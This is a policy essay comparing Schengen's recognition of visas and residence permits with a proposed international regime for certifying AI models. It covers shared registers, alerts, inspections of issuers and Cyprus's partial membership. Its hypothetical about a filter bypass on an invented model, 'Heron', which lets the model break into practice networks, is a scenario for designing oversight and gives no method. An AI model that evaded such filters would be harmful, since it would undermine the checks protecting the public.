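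The expanded VIS may launch even later than 2027, because it was due to follow ETIAS, an online travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa. In August 2026 the EU postponed ETIAS indefinitely (Euronews, *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely*, 2026). Corry (2026), in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, blamed technical failures in the Entry/Exit System and wrote that eu-LISA's board would discuss a new plan in September. Three months before the postponement, the Commission had said that the Entry/Exit System was operating efficiently overall.

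Schengen states have thus recognised long-stay visas and residence permits for years without a central record of who has applied for them. An AI regime could also begin with an incomplete register, but this would be harder to justify, since it would need to record perhaps hundreds of models a year, while Schengen states issue about ten million visas. Connecting the states before each has built a separate system would also be cheaper. The expanded VIS cost eu-LISA 12.7 million euros in one year, partly because every delay meant keeping contractors for longer.

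### A register for AI certificates

An AI register would combine the warnings of the SIS with the application history of the VIS. It could have six kinds of entry.

| Entry | Who makes it | What other states do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The issuer that receives it | Reject a second application for the same model while the first is open |
| Refusal | The issuer that refused | Ask for the reasons before testing a close variant |
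| Certificate | The issuer that approved | Let the model in, within the certificate's conditions |
| Incident | Any state, after a report from a developer, user or researcher | Check whether the same thing has happened at home |
| Suspension | The issuing state, or another state for its own territory | Consult, and stop new sales if a second laboratory confirms the danger |
| Withdrawal | The issuing state | End recognition permanently for that version |

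Issuers would have to search the register twice, once when an application arrived and again just before they signed the certificate. The second search matters because testing can take weeks, and another state may discover a fault in the meantime.

The hardest part would be deciding when two entries concern the same model. The VIS can use fingerprints, which stay the same when a traveller changes his name. Even slight retraining would give Heron a new cryptographic fingerprint, so its developer could submit it as a new product called Egret. Developers should therefore have to declare which earlier models each new model is based on, and lose the certificate if they lie. Issuers could also compare the two models' answers.

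The AI Act already requires part of this. Under Article 45, a notified body must tell the authority that supervises it about the certificates it issues, refuses, restricts, suspends or withdraws. It must also tell other notified bodies about the negative decisions and, if they ask, about the certificates it has issued. A German notified body should therefore hear when a French one refuses to certify an emotion-recognition system.

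Article 45 works more like letters between assessors than like the SIS, since it does not itself require the German assessor to search a common record before approving a system. It covers decisions, so a developer that expects to fail and withdraws its application in time may leave no refusal to report. It also does not help with Heron, which notified bodies do not certify. Developers report serious incidents to public authorities under other parts of the Act, so somebody still has to connect an incident with the certificate.

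Countries outside the EU have less to build on. Qiao and colleagues studied 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. They also found marked gaps in cross-border exchange of risk information and in joint exercises. States that cannot collect incident reports at home will have little to put in a shared register, so they would have to set up national reporting before the register or alongside it.

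### A serious fault after certification

Suppose that on Monday 7 June 2027 a researcher in Toronto finds a way around Heron's filter. When Canadian testers use this method, Heron breaks into 14 of 40 practice networks, exceeding the limit of 5. Singapore certified Heron in January, and the developer runs it on its own servers.

Now suppose that testers find an equally serious fault in a certified model with downloadable weights. The model could be Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot made public on 4 November 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The fault and the certificate are invented in both cases.

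| Date | Heron, on the developer's servers | A downloadable model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 June | Canada suspends Heron at home and enters an alert | Canada does the same, but existing copies keep working |
| Tuesday 8 June | British testers reproduce the fault. All recognising states suspend Heron, and the developer cuts off access there | All recognising states suspend the model. The developer takes down its download page, but other sites still have the files |
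| Thursday 10 June | The issuing state confirms the fault and suspends the certificate | The issuing state does the same, and cloud companies in the area stop offering the model |
| Monday 21 June | The developer submits a new version with a repaired filter | The developer publishes a safer version, but nobody has to install it |
| Monday 5 July | The issuing state withdraws the old certificate and certifies the new version | The issuing state withdraws the certificate, and people who want the dangerous version keep it |

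The procedure works well for Heron. Customers in the area lose access about a day after Canada's alert and get a repaired version four weeks later. But Heron had been on sale with this fault for up to 146 days before anyone reported it. Paying researchers to look for faults could shorten that period by months, whereas faster consultation could save a few hours at the end of it.

For the downloadable model, withdrawal mostly changes what people may lawfully do and does little to stop them using it. If 50,000 people have downloaded the weights and 99 per cent of them delete their copies, 500 copies remain. Their owners can make more, and criminals are among the people least likely to delete theirs. An SIS alert lets an officer stop Karim the next time he enters the area, but someone with a copy on a laptop in Montreal can keep using it without any further check.

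Withdrawal would still do some good. Banks and hospitals would normally stop using a model that had lost its certificate, and most ordinary users depend on cloud companies that can remove it. A prompt alert would also give possible victims time to repair the weaknesses that the model exploits. These benefits justify keeping downloadable models in the register, even though withdrawing a certificate cannot fully undo the effects of certifying published weights.

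States should therefore do most of their checking before the developer publishes the weights. The issuer would test the model without its filter, because anyone with the weights can remove the filter. Other states would then have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to raise objections, as they can with some short-stay visas. Approval should require two issuers chosen by lot, and silence from the other states should count as consent, because otherwise one understaffed office could block every model. This would delay useful free models by a month or more, so it makes sense only for models powerful enough to cause serious damage.

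### Trade secrets

Developers will object that a shared register exposes their plans. An application shows that a new model is nearly ready, and a refusal may reveal how the model works or what it does badly. Some officials reading the register would work for governments that want a rival company to succeed.

Most of this information does not need to go into the register. A SIS alert can be short because officials exchange further details through the SIRENE bureaux when a case requires it. An AI entry could likewise list only the developer, version, fingerprint, decision and type of fault, while the test records stay with the issuer. Applications and refusals for unreleased models could stay hidden until the same developer applied elsewhere, and then be visible only to the second issuer, so that a competitor's government could not find them by browsing the register.

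Some information would still leak, because the second issuer has to know why the first refused in order to test for the same fault. States could make officials personally liable for passing on secrets and keep a log of every search. A developer that still found this unacceptable could apply for a certificate valid only in the issuing state. Other states would then have no right to its records, but they would not have to admit its model.

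### Findings that could help an attacker

Describing a fault in an alert may be dangerous. If Canada's alert explained how to get around Heron's filter, a leak from any recognising state could give criminals the method before the developer had repaired the filter. The danger lasts longer if the model's weights can be downloaded, since nobody can repair the copies already in use.

The ruling on R.N.N.S. and K.A. suggests a workable way to divide the information. An applicant is entitled to the specific ground and, where appropriate, the essence of the reasons, but not necessarily to every piece of evidence. Canada could tell all states that Heron fails the cyberattack test with its filter on, and send the exact method only to Singapore, the British laboratory and the developer, which needs it to make the repair.

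The other states would then suspend Heron without seeing the full evidence. That is reasonable for a few weeks if a laboratory in a third country has reproduced the result. A permanent exclusion should require more, including a review by experts who can see all the evidence and have no stake in the outcome. Dutch judges could not review the grounds for the other state's objection, and an AI regime should not repeat that weakness when a product's whole market depends on whether the objection is justified.

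### Politically motivated alerts

A government might enter an alert to protect a domestic company or to punish a rival country. The SIS has some defences against misuse. Before entering an ordinary refusal alert on security grounds, a state must assess the individual case, conclude that the person is a threat and adopt a formal decision, which the person can challenge in court. It must also consider whether the case is important enough for an alert. As in E's case, the alert for the whole area lapses if another state keeps the person's permit.

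The SIS also holds alerts that are openly political. When the EU bans someone from travelling as part of its sanctions, the state holding the presidency of the Council enters the alert under a separate article. This keeps a collective foreign-policy decision apart from one state's judgement that a person is dangerous. An AI register could make the same distinction. Members that wanted to exclude models from a hostile country would have to decide together and label the entry as a sanction, and no state could present it as a failed safety test.

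The best safeguard for safety alerts is confirmation by a second laboratory. Canada could suspend Heron at home on its own evidence, but the suspension would extend to the rest of the area only after testers in a third country had reproduced the fault. That country should be chosen by lot, because Canada might otherwise pick an ally. If the testers could not reproduce the fault, Canada would have to withdraw its area-wide alert but could keep its domestic ban.

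This rule would delay some justified warnings by a day or so. States could allow an exception for extreme dangers and suspend a model everywhere on a single alert. If one such alert in five were correct, the exception would be worthwhile when leaving a dangerous model on the market would do more than four times as much harm as a needless suspension (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4). A model that could help shut down hospitals would easily meet that condition. If a government abused the exception and only one alert in twenty were correct, the harm would have to be more than 19 times as great. The members should therefore publish each state's record and withdraw the exception from any state whose alerts were usually wrong.

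## Inspecting issuers and suspending recognition

An alert warns other states about only one traveller or one model, so it does not protect them from a careless issuer, whose next applicant will probably have no alert. Austria also needs to know how well Portugal examines visa applications and guards its part of the outer border, and it needs some protection if Portugal does either badly. Schengen states have a detailed system for inspecting one another, but their ways of protecting themselves from a member that fails are much cruder.

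### How Schengen states inspect one another

Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/922* (2022), the European Commission and the member states run the inspections together. The Commission picks each team from a pool of national experts. A visiting team has at least three of these experts and at most two Commission officials. National experts may not inspect the state that employs them.

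Every state has one regular evaluation in each seven-year cycle. The state answers a questionnaire the year before and receives the visit's timetable at least six weeks ahead. Inspectors can also visit consulates, so a team could watch Portuguese officials handle applications in Rabat. The state must give inspectors "full and unimpeded access to all areas, premises and documents" they need and let them question staff directly.

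A consulate that became careless at a random point in the cycle would go three and a half years on average before its next regular evaluation. The Commission can therefore send a team outside the timetable, for instance when it learns of a problem that could affect the whole area. These visits are called unannounced, but the state normally gets at least 24 hours' notice. It gets none when inspectors are checking whether it keeps its internal borders open, and it may get none when there is good evidence of serious violations of fundamental rights. The European Parliament had wanted to abolish the notice, according to Agence Europe (2022). With a day's notice, a consulate can put its best officers on duty but would hardly have time to rewrite a year of visa files.

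Inspectors grade each finding as "best practice", "improvement necessary" or "non-compliant". Non-compliant findings amount to a "serious deficiency" if the problems found could violate fundamental rights or significantly harm another state or the whole Schengen area. A serious deficiency speeds up the procedure and gives national ministers in the Council a larger role.

| Step | Ordinary finding | Serious deficiency |
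|---|---|---|
| State receives the draft report | Within 4 weeks of the visit | Within 2 weeks |
| Commission adopts the report | Within 4 months of the visit | Within 6 weeks if the case is urgent |
| Recommendations | Usually part of the report | Commission proposes them within 6 weeks of the report, and the Council decides within a month |
| State submits an action plan | Within 2 months | Within 1 month |
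| Commission reviews the plan | Within 1 month | Within 2 weeks |
| Return visit | Optional | Within a year of the first visit |
| Closing the case | The Commission decides | The Council decides, after a further visit |

An ordinary case can take seven months to reach a reviewed plan, and an urgent one a little over five. But a state with a serious deficiency must start fixing it at once. If the deficiency seriously threatens security inside the area, the Council tries to make recommendations within two weeks of a proposal.

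The regulation sets no fines and does not let other states stop recognising the visas or permits of a state that fails an inspection. It relies mainly on pressure from other governments, though the Commission can take a state to court for breaking EU law. Inspectors check only how a state applies Schengen law. They could object if Portuguese officials had skipped the SIS search before granting Salma's permit, but not if Portugal set a low salary threshold for foreign engineers. Lawful leniency like that seen in Italy and Hungary can therefore pass an inspection.

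### The inspections of 2025

The European Commission evaluated Bulgaria, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Switzerland in 2025 and carried out targeted monitoring in Greece, France, Italy and Cyprus. More than 500 experts took part in the evaluation system. The evaluations found that consulates generally examined visa applications well, although some had long delays. None of the five evaluated countries had a contact point for police information that fully met the EU's rules. Nineteen member states had told the Commission that they had fully written those rules into national law, so visits can reveal problems that official notifications do not.

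The only unannounced evaluation that year was in Portugal, where inspectors found serious deficiencies in the border checks at Lisbon Airport in December. Portugal began fixing them with help from Frontex, the EU's border agency. Salma's permit was still valid in Vienna. The finding was about border checks, but even a damning report on Portuguese permits would not have allowed Austria to reject hers automatically.

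It is harder to tell how quickly states fix their faults. The Commission closed the action plans of Luxembourg, Portugal and Sweden on visa policy. Its 2026 report used a scoreboard that averages progress across all the states in six areas, and did not give the number of overdue recommendations. An average can hide a state that does nothing. If 28 states had carried out 90 per cent of their recommendations and one had carried out none, the average would still be about 87 per cent. An AI regime should publish each issuer's overdue fixes separately, with dates.

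### Border checks by one state

A government that has lost confidence in its neighbours can bring back checks at its own borders. It can do so only if it faces a serious threat to public policy or internal security, and the checks must be necessary and proportionate. It must notify the European Commission and the other states, but it does not need their approval. The Commission describes the decision as a prerogative of each state and a last resort.

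On 24 November 2026 eight states had such checks: Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland and Sweden. Their current periods end between March and June 2027, according to *European Union/Schengen Area* (2026), an alert from the immigration law firm Fragomen. Ten states had checks in 2025. Each period is short, but several of the eight have renewed theirs in various forms since late 2015. Most checks are occasional, so Salma could still take a train from Vienna to Munich without meeting an officer.

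PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission issues opinions on temporary internal border controls in Schengen Area* explains that these controls are limited to two years in principle, with a possible third year in exceptional situations. On 2 June 2026 Magnus Brunner, the EU's migration commissioner, said that modern border systems now allowed states to work towards ending the checks, according to a European Commission press release (2026). Two days later, Euronews' *Germany rejects EU request to scrap internal border controls* (2026) reported Germany's refusal. By August, Germany had been checking travellers at all its borders for about two years, and Tageblatt's *Dobrindt will Grenzkontrollen bis mindestens Mitte März* (2026) reported that the government wanted to continue until at least mid-March 2027.

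Few of these checks seem to be a response to careless issuers. The Commission lists states' reasons in *Member States' notifications of the temporary reintroduction of border control* (2026). In the notifications from October 2024 to August 2026, states cited irregular migration, terrorism, Russian sabotage, summits and a football match between Napoli and Eintracht Frankfurt. Slovakia checked its borders with Hungary and Austria because of foot-and-mouth disease. No state cited another member's visas or residence permits.

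A dispute over the outer border shows the weakest-entry-point problem more clearly. Onvista's *Dänemark verlängert Kontrollen an deutscher Grenze* (2026) reported that tens of thousands of migrants crossed from Morocco into Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa, in late July 2026. Italy began checks on flights and ferries from Spain on 1 August. A week later Spain began checks on flights and ferries from Italy, citing a similar risk of onward migration. Al Bawaba's *EU nations halt Schengen free-travel with Spain* (2026) reported that Finland and Denmark were also checking travellers from Spain. In October Denmark gave Ceuta, about 2,000 kilometres away, as one reason for extending checks at its border with Germany.

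### Greece and the Council's procedure

The Schengen Borders Code has a separate procedure for a state that fails to control the outer border. Under Article 29, if serious deficiencies persist and put the whole area at risk, the Council can act on a Commission proposal and recommend that other states bring back checks at their internal borders. The checks can last up to six months at a time and two years in all. A state can decline the recommendation, but it must explain why.

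The Council first used this procedure because of Greece. The UN refugee agency counted more than 850,000 people who reached Greece by sea in 2015. That November, inspectors made unannounced visits to the Greek land border with Turkey and to the islands of Chios and Samos. They found that officials were not properly identifying and registering everyone who arrived, and were not systematically checking travel documents against security databases.

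In February 2016 the Council made 50 recommendations to Greece and gave it three months to carry them out. In May the Commission found that Greece had made progress but serious deficiencies remained. The Council then recommended that Austria, Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Norway keep checks at certain borders for six months. It extended the recommendation three times, and the last period ended in November 2017. All five states then continued with checks on their own authority.

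In the Greek case, inspectors documented the failure and other governments agreed on it, whereas a state that acts alone judges both the threat and its own response. But the Council's procedure took six months from the first visit to the recommendation of internal checks, and Germany and Austria had already been checking travellers since September 2015.

### Correcting the issuer or moving the check

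Greece did improve. The Commission reported that Greek officials entered fingerprints in the EU's asylum database for 8 per cent of arriving migrants in September 2015 and 78 per cent in January 2016. The January figure dates from after the inspection but before the Council recommended any checks. The inspection was not the only cause, because the EU had also sent staff and equipment, and the German and Austrian checks may have added pressure. Arrivals by sea fell to about 173,000 in 2016, mainly because of an agreement between the EU and Turkey and the closure of the route through the Balkans.

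The internal checks that the Council recommended probably did little to improve Greek border control. Officers on Danish ferries could find people whom Greece had failed to register, but they could not register new arrivals on Samos. The checks shifted part of the work to northern states, which also had to recheck people who had entered properly.

Moving checks to an internal border can also shift the burden to a neighbouring country. Germany introduced checks at its Polish border in October 2023. Poland began its own checks on the same border in July 2025, so each country was paying officers to check people coming from the other. Poland later told the Commission that a growing number of irregular migrants on the Polish side were placing a disproportionate burden on it.

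Border checks are particularly bad at catching permits that should not have been granted. An Austrian officer who looks at Salma's permit cannot tell how carefully Portugal examined her application, so she will usually get through even if Portugal should have refused it.

Canada would be in a better position with Heron, the language model in the earlier examples, because Canadian testers could repeat the cyberattack test themselves. Suspending recognition and testing at home would protect Canadians even if Singapore never improved. But it would bring back the repeated testing that recognition was supposed to avoid. A country without testers could only ban the model or accept the risk, so it would benefit much more from a better issuer than from a right to run its own checks.

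### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest existing proposal for AI. Under this proposal, states would create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies or AI projects. To be certified, a country would have to meet international standards for overseeing AI. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exports of specialised chips to those countries, and the organisation could make both bans a condition of certification. The model draws on international bodies for aviation, shipping and combating money laundering.

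Under this proposal, Canada would check whether Singapore supervises its developers properly, whereas recognising an individual certificate involves checking whether Heron passed a particular test. Certifying countries has a clear advantage against the weakest-entry-point problem because it can exclude a lenient issuer before a developer applies there. In the earlier example with three issuers, excluding the lenient one cut an unsafe model's chance of entering from 25.5 to 6.9 per cent. The trade ban would also give a country outside the system a reason to improve, while refusing a certificate affects only one developer.

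A country with good regulators can still pass a dangerous model. Failing a country's inspection would also punish every exporter there, including firms whose AI was safe. Members might therefore hesitate to fail an important trading partner. Canada, for example, would find it very hard to ban a large share of American goods, however poor American oversight became. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a car part.

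States could combine the two methods by certifying the issuer and also requiring a certificate for each powerful model. Schengen works much like this, since Portugal had to pass an evaluation before it joined and Salma still needs her own permit. The penalty for a failed evaluation could then be narrower than a trade ban. Canada would stop accepting new certificates from the issuer that failed, but Singaporean companies could still sell models approved by another issuer.

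### Challenging one notified body

Article 37 of the EU's AI Act is narrower and applies to individual notified bodies. If there is reason to doubt that a body is competent or still meets its obligations, the Commission investigates. If it finds a failure, it asks the member state that designated the body to correct the problem, if necessary by suspending or withdrawing the designation. If the state does not act, the Commission may suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself.

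The Commission has no such power over Portugal's consulates. One reason may be that companies can move to another notified body, but no other country can decide who lives in Portugal. Article 36 makes the move easier by letting properly issued certificates remain valid for nine months after a designation ends, if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

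Article 37 would have been useful in a case like the PIP breast implants, but only once somebody had become suspicious. It does not set a timetable of inspections, so the national authorities that supervise notified bodies do most of the routine work. It also does not cover Heron, because Heron is a general-purpose model. A recognition regime for such models would need regular inspections, like Schengen's, and a power to remove issuers, like the one in Article 37.

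### What AI inspectors would need

Inspectors would need the complete test records, including abandoned attempts, changes to the instructions, and messages between the issuer and the developer. A final report might show that Heron broke into 3 of 40 practice networks but omit that it broke into 9 on the first attempt, before the issuer removed one of Heron's tools at the developer's request.

They would also need to repeat tests on a sample of certified models. Suppose that an issuer has certified 20 models, that two of them are unsafe, and that a repeated test always identifies an unsafe model. If inspectors choose at random, their chance of finding at least one of the two depends on how many they retest:

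| Models retested | Chance of finding an unsafe one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 15 | 95% |

Inspecting a small sample of each issuer's files would miss many careless issuers, and inspecting a large one would cost nearly as much as testing every model again. Inspectors could do better by starting with models that passed narrowly, have many users or failed elsewhere. They should still pick a few at random, so that an issuer cannot predict which files they will open.

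Inspectors would have to know as much about testing as the people they inspect. A team might need one person who can rerun a cyberattack test, another who can judge whether the sample was large enough, and an investigator who can spot signs of bribery or pressure. Schengen can draw on thousands of border guards and visa officers in 29 countries. Far fewer people can test leading AI models, and many of them work for the companies that build those models. States would probably have to train inspectors together and lend them to one another.

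AI inspectors need stricter independence rules than Schengen inspectors do. A Dutch visa officer has no financial interest in whether Portugal passes an inspection, but an AI inspector might own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. Inspectors should have to sell such shares and wait perhaps two years before inspecting work on a former employer's models. Developers could pay for inspections through a general levy, as long as they could not choose the inspectors or negotiate the fee.

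Penalties should increase by steps, because members would rarely use a system in which the only serious penalty was expulsion. The steps might look like this:

| Finding | Penalty | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Poor records, but no wrong decisions found | A repair plan with a deadline | Remain valid |
| A few wrong decisions | A second issuer must approve every new certificate | Remain valid while inspectors retest a larger sample |
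| Frequent wrong decisions | Other states stop recognising new certificates | Expire after a few months unless another issuer approves the model |
| Fraud, or refusal to admit inspectors | Other states suspend recognition at once | Other states suspend them until another issuer has retested the models |

The second step fills a gap in Schengen's rules, which offer little between recommendations and border checks. It would let the issuer keep working and its staff keep learning, while protecting other countries almost immediately. In the earlier example, an unsafe model had a 20 per cent chance of passing the lenient issuer. If the strict issuer also had to approve the model, and the two issuers' mistakes were independent, the chance of it passing both would be 0.4 per cent.

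### Sovereignty, secrecy and capture

Governments may object that foreign officials have no right to inspect a national laboratory. Schengen states accepted foreign inspections because each wanted access to the others' territory, and AI issuers could likewise accept them in return for recognition of their certificates. Singapore could also keep a separate certificate for its own market, which other countries would have no right to inspect and no duty to accept. This answers the objection for most countries, but a government whose companies build the leading models might refuse inspections and still expect others to accept its certificates. Its partners would then have to decide whether they wanted the models enough to accept the certificates without inspections.

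Secrecy complicates inspections because test records may contain attack methods and commercial secrets. Schengen inspectors must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission consults the inspected state before deciding which parts of a report to publish. AI inspectors could read sensitive records on the issuer's premises and take away only their conclusions. They should always publish the grade, the penalty and the deadline for correcting faults, because otherwise a lenient issuer could use confidentiality to conceal its failings. If a government withholds an essential test from its partners on national security grounds, they should not have to recognise a certificate that depends on it.

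Inspectors can also come to serve the interests of the people they inspect. Experts from one issuer may be lenient with another that will soon inspect them. This risk is modest among 29 Schengen states, but it would be serious among three AI issuers whose staff all know one another. Each team should include people from countries that recognise certificates without issuing any, because these countries bear the risk of a bad decision and have no laboratory to protect. They may lack experts at first, so they could begin by supplying the investigators and auditors.

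### The lack of a common court

Canada and Singapore share no court that could decide whether a suspension was lawful, as the Court of Justice can in the EU. Such a court helps individuals most. Spain had ignored Finland's letters for years, but the Nigerian man with a Spanish permit whom Finland had banned from the Schengen area could still rely on the court's ruling in his case.

Courts have been less successful at limiting border checks. After Austria fined a traveller for refusing to show a travel document at the Slovenian border, the Court of Justice held in 2022 that Austria could not continue its checks there beyond six months, then the usual limit, unless it faced a new threat. Legislators raised the limit in 2024, and Austria still had checks at that border in the summer of 2026.

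National courts can also interpret a time limit generously. In March 2025, France's highest administrative court upheld the country's border checks by treating an October 2024 decision as a new reintroduction rather than a continuation, according to Modern Ghana's *Increasing border checks across Europe test Schengen free movement*. The Brussels Times' *Will the Schengen zone get any bigger?* (2026) reports that Germany's checks also face legal challenges.

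An AI regime could do without a full court if its members agreed to arbitration on a narrow question, such as whether the inspectors' evidence supports the penalty. Three arbitrators, one of whom should be a technical expert from a country with no stake in the case, could answer that within weeks. Each state would keep the right to suspend certificates in its own territory during arbitration. Members should also agree not to retaliate. If Canada suspends Singapore's certificates because of a failed inspection, Singapore should need a separate safety finding before it suspends Canada's. The Spanish and Italian notifications of August 2026 show how quickly two governments can start checking each other.

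### Recognition that ends for other reasons

Swiss medical devices lost their recognition in the EU on 26 May 2021 because the two sides had not updated their agreement to match the EU's new device law. Nobody had found that Swiss assessors were careless or that the devices had become less safe. The EU had made an update depend on progress towards a broader agreement about Switzerland's place in the single market, and the Swiss government broke off talks on that broader agreement the same day.

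A Swiss company that made hip implants therefore had to appoint a representative inside the EU and change its labels, even if the implants themselves had not changed. Switzerland continued to accept EU certificates because its hospitals needed the devices, so recognition became one-way. In 2022 the Swiss parliament also asked the government to allow devices approved in the United States. A state that loses recognition from one partner may turn to another with different rules.

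Admission to Schengen can also depend on unrelated politics. Bulgaria and Romania met the technical criteria well over a decade before they became full members in January 2025. The Brussels Times attributes the delay to disputes over migration and labour mobility. A country outside a recognition area has not necessarily failed an inspection, and buyers should not treat the loss of recognition as proof of danger.

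The Swiss case also bears on how much a developer can rely on a certificate. If Canada could drop Singapore's certificates during a dispute over fish or steel, a cautious company would get a Canadian certificate as well, and the saving from recognition would disappear. An agreement could allow immediate suspension only after a published safety finding. A state leaving for other reasons would have to give perhaps a year's notice, and existing certificates would remain valid during that time. When either side changed its rules, a joint committee would have six months to decide whether the two sets were still equivalent.

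Governments could still break such promises, just as they have stretched the time limits on border checks. But they would have to break them openly, and they could label a political withdrawal as such, like a sanction in the shared register. The notice period would also give developers time to have their models tested elsewhere before their customers lost access.

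## Cyprus, Ireland and the problem of partial membership

Cyprus and Ireland are EU members but take part in only some of Schengen's rules. Cyprus has been required to work towards full membership since it joined the EU in 2004, but the other states have not yet admitted it. Ireland has an opt-out with no end date and takes part only in some rules on police cooperation and information sharing.

Cyprus and Ireland are useful test cases because a state partly inside a recognition area may accept documents without having its own accepted, or see only some warnings. An AI regime would face the same questions as soon as a new state applied to join. Nobody has shown that either country is Schengen's weakest entry point.

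### Cyprus and one-way recognition

Salma can fly to Larnaca on her Portuguese residence permit and stay for up to 90 days without a Cypriot visa. Her friend Nadia, a Moroccan living in Nicosia on a Cypriot permit, needs a Schengen visa to visit Salma in Lisbon. This is one-way recognition, in which a state accepts documents from states that do not accept its own.

The legal basis is Decision No 565/2014, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in May 2014 for Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus and Romania. All four had to join Schengen eventually. The decision let them treat a Schengen visa for two or more entries, a long-stay visa or a residence permit as equivalent to their own short-stay visas. Croatia joined Schengen in 2023, and Bulgaria and Romania became full members in 2025, so the decision now matters only for Cyprus.

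The arrangement saves Cyprus from examining people a Schengen state has already examined, and it brings in visitors. Cyprus accepts the risk of other states' mistakes without exposing them to its own. The disadvantage for Nadia is that she has to apply for a visa for every holiday.

| | Cyprus in December 2026 | After full membership, under the Commission's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Documents Cyprus accepts | Schengen visas for two or more entries, long-stay visas and residence permits | The same documents, and single-entry Schengen visas |
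| Cypriot documents that Schengen states accept | Citizens' passports and identity cards, but not visas or ordinary residence permits | Visas and residence permits as well, for short visits |
| Databases | SIS since July 2023, with preparations for the VIS | SIS, VIS and the Entry/Exit System |
| Remaining checks | All journeys to and from Schengen states, and crossings of the Green Line | Non-EU nationals leaving for another Schengen state, and crossings of the Green Line |

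Some relatives of EU citizens are an exception. If Nadia were married to a Greek and had the residence card that EU law gives such relatives, she could travel with her husband to Lisbon without a visa. That right comes from the EU's rules on free movement, which apply in Cyprus and Ireland whether or not they are in Schengen.

### The Green Line and the British bases

Turkish forces have occupied the north of Cyprus since 1974. The whole island joined the EU, so the ceasefire line between the two parts, called the Green Line, is not an external EU border. But EU law does not apply in the areas the government cannot control, and a separate 2004 regulation governs who may cross the line.

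The European Commission's *Commission reports reaffirm EU commitment to Cyprus reunification* (2026) gives a record 7.79 million authorised crossings of the line in 2025, or about 21,000 a day. Most people who cross live on the island or are visiting it, but a traveller can also fly from Istanbul to Ercan airport in the north, where officials the EU does not recognise decide whether to admit him. If he could then cross to the south and fly to Vienna without a passport check, their decision would have helped him reach Austria.

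The Commission tried to prevent this in the proposal it adopted on 1 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *Schengen expansion nears as Cyprus clears major EU membership hurdle* (2026), the proposal would require checks at the Green Line to meet "equivalent Schengen standards" and would set rules for onward travel. Cyprus Mail's *Schengen* (2026) reports that non-EU nationals who arrived at Ercan, Kyrenia or Famagusta would not be allowed to travel directly from Cyprus to the rest of Schengen, even if they could lawfully cross to the south.

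A Commission spokesman said in Cyprus Mail's *Passport checks for third-country nationals will remain after Cyprus joins Schengen* (2026) that other non-EU nationals would still face a check when they left Cyprus for another Schengen state. Nadia would no longer need a visa for Lisbon, but an officer would still check her passport in Larnaca. Cyprus would therefore join with what looks like a permanent exception to Schengen's best-known benefit, travel without border checks.

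The Cypriot government says nothing will change at the nine crossing points, according to Cyprus Mail's *Letymbiotis* (2026). This is compatible with the Commission's higher standards if officers keep the same procedure but search better databases. Politis' *Cyprus Moves Closer to Schengen Membership* describes roughly this plan and adds that families that include a non-EU citizen are worried about how the new rules will affect them.

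Britain's two military areas on Cyprus, which it kept when the island became independent in 1960, also complicate matters because neither is part of the EU. Some people cross between north and south through the eastern one. The Commission wants systematic checks there in both directions and closer cooperation with the Cypriot police, who can check travellers against the SIS. One way into Schengen would therefore depend partly on the British authorities, even though the UK has left the EU.

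### A technical finding and a political vote

An undated Stockwatch report from before Croatia joined quoted a European commissioner as saying that Cyprus was not yet ready even to be evaluated for Schengen membership. A Commission vice-president put it fourth in line, behind Bulgaria, Romania and Croatia, and mentioned the Green Line as one reason.

Evaluators examined Cyprus between 2019 and 2023, and the Council made 120 recommendations. More monitoring followed in December 2025. Politis' *Schengen Report on Cyprus to Be Formally Presented to EU Council* says that the resulting report was positive about the country's technical preparations and that a committee of member states endorsed it on 26 June 2026. On 1 December the Commission concluded that Cyprus had carried out all 120 recommendations. The country had strengthened border surveillance, trained more staff and improved information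 sharing between police forces.

The Council must still agree unanimously, after consulting the European Parliament. Two days after the announcement, Nicholas Ioannides, Cyprus's deputy minister for migration, said that the 25 EU states in Schengen "need time", according to Cyprus Mail's *EU states ‘need time’ before Schengen decision on Cyprus, Ioannides says* (2026). The same day, Cyprus Mail's *Germany cautious over Cyprus’ Schengen accession and Green Line* (2026) reported that Germany was among the cautious governments.

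The Greek government aims for Cyprus to join Schengen on 1 July 2027, the day Greece takes over the presidency of the Council (Cyprus Mail, *Greece aims for Cyprus to join Schengen on July 1, Christodoulides says*, 2026). That date is possible but leaves little room for delay, since EU officials expected the remaining steps to take at least six months (Gaveas, *Η Κομισιόν «ανοίγει» την πόρτα της Σένγκεν στην Κύπρο*, 2026).

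Admission would also make the residence permits that Cyprus has already given to some foreign investors more valuable. These permits are now of little use elsewhere in Europe, but from the first day of full membership, every valid one would let its holder visit 29 other countries. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus to tighten ‘golden visa’ scheme ahead of Schengen entry* (2026) reports that Ioannides told a parliamentary committee in September that Cyprus would tighten the permit scheme before joining, and that the authorities were checking thousands of permits issued since 2013.

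An AI regime should copy this check of old documents. If a new member had certified 200 models for its own market, other states should not have to accept all 200 certificates on the day it joined. They could recognise only new certificates at first, and accept the older ones after another issuer had retested a sample of the models.

### Passports sold to investors

Because Cyprus has so far been outside the border-free area, its residence permits have not allowed their holders to travel freely within it. Cypriot citizens, however, are also EU citizens and may live and work in any EU state. Between 2007 and 2020 Cyprus granted citizenship to foreign investors, who in the later years typically had to invest about two million euros, often in property. An investor who became a citizen by buying property in Limassol could move to Lisbon, while Nadia could not spend a weekend there on her Cypriot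 residence permit.

Cyprus ended the scheme in November 2020, after undercover reporting by Al Jazeera caused a scandal. An official inquiry led by Myron Nicolatos, a former president of the Supreme Court, reported in 2021 that the government had granted 6,779 passports under the scheme, about 53 per cent of them unlawfully. Many of the unlawful passports had gone to investors' relatives, whom the law at the time did not cover.

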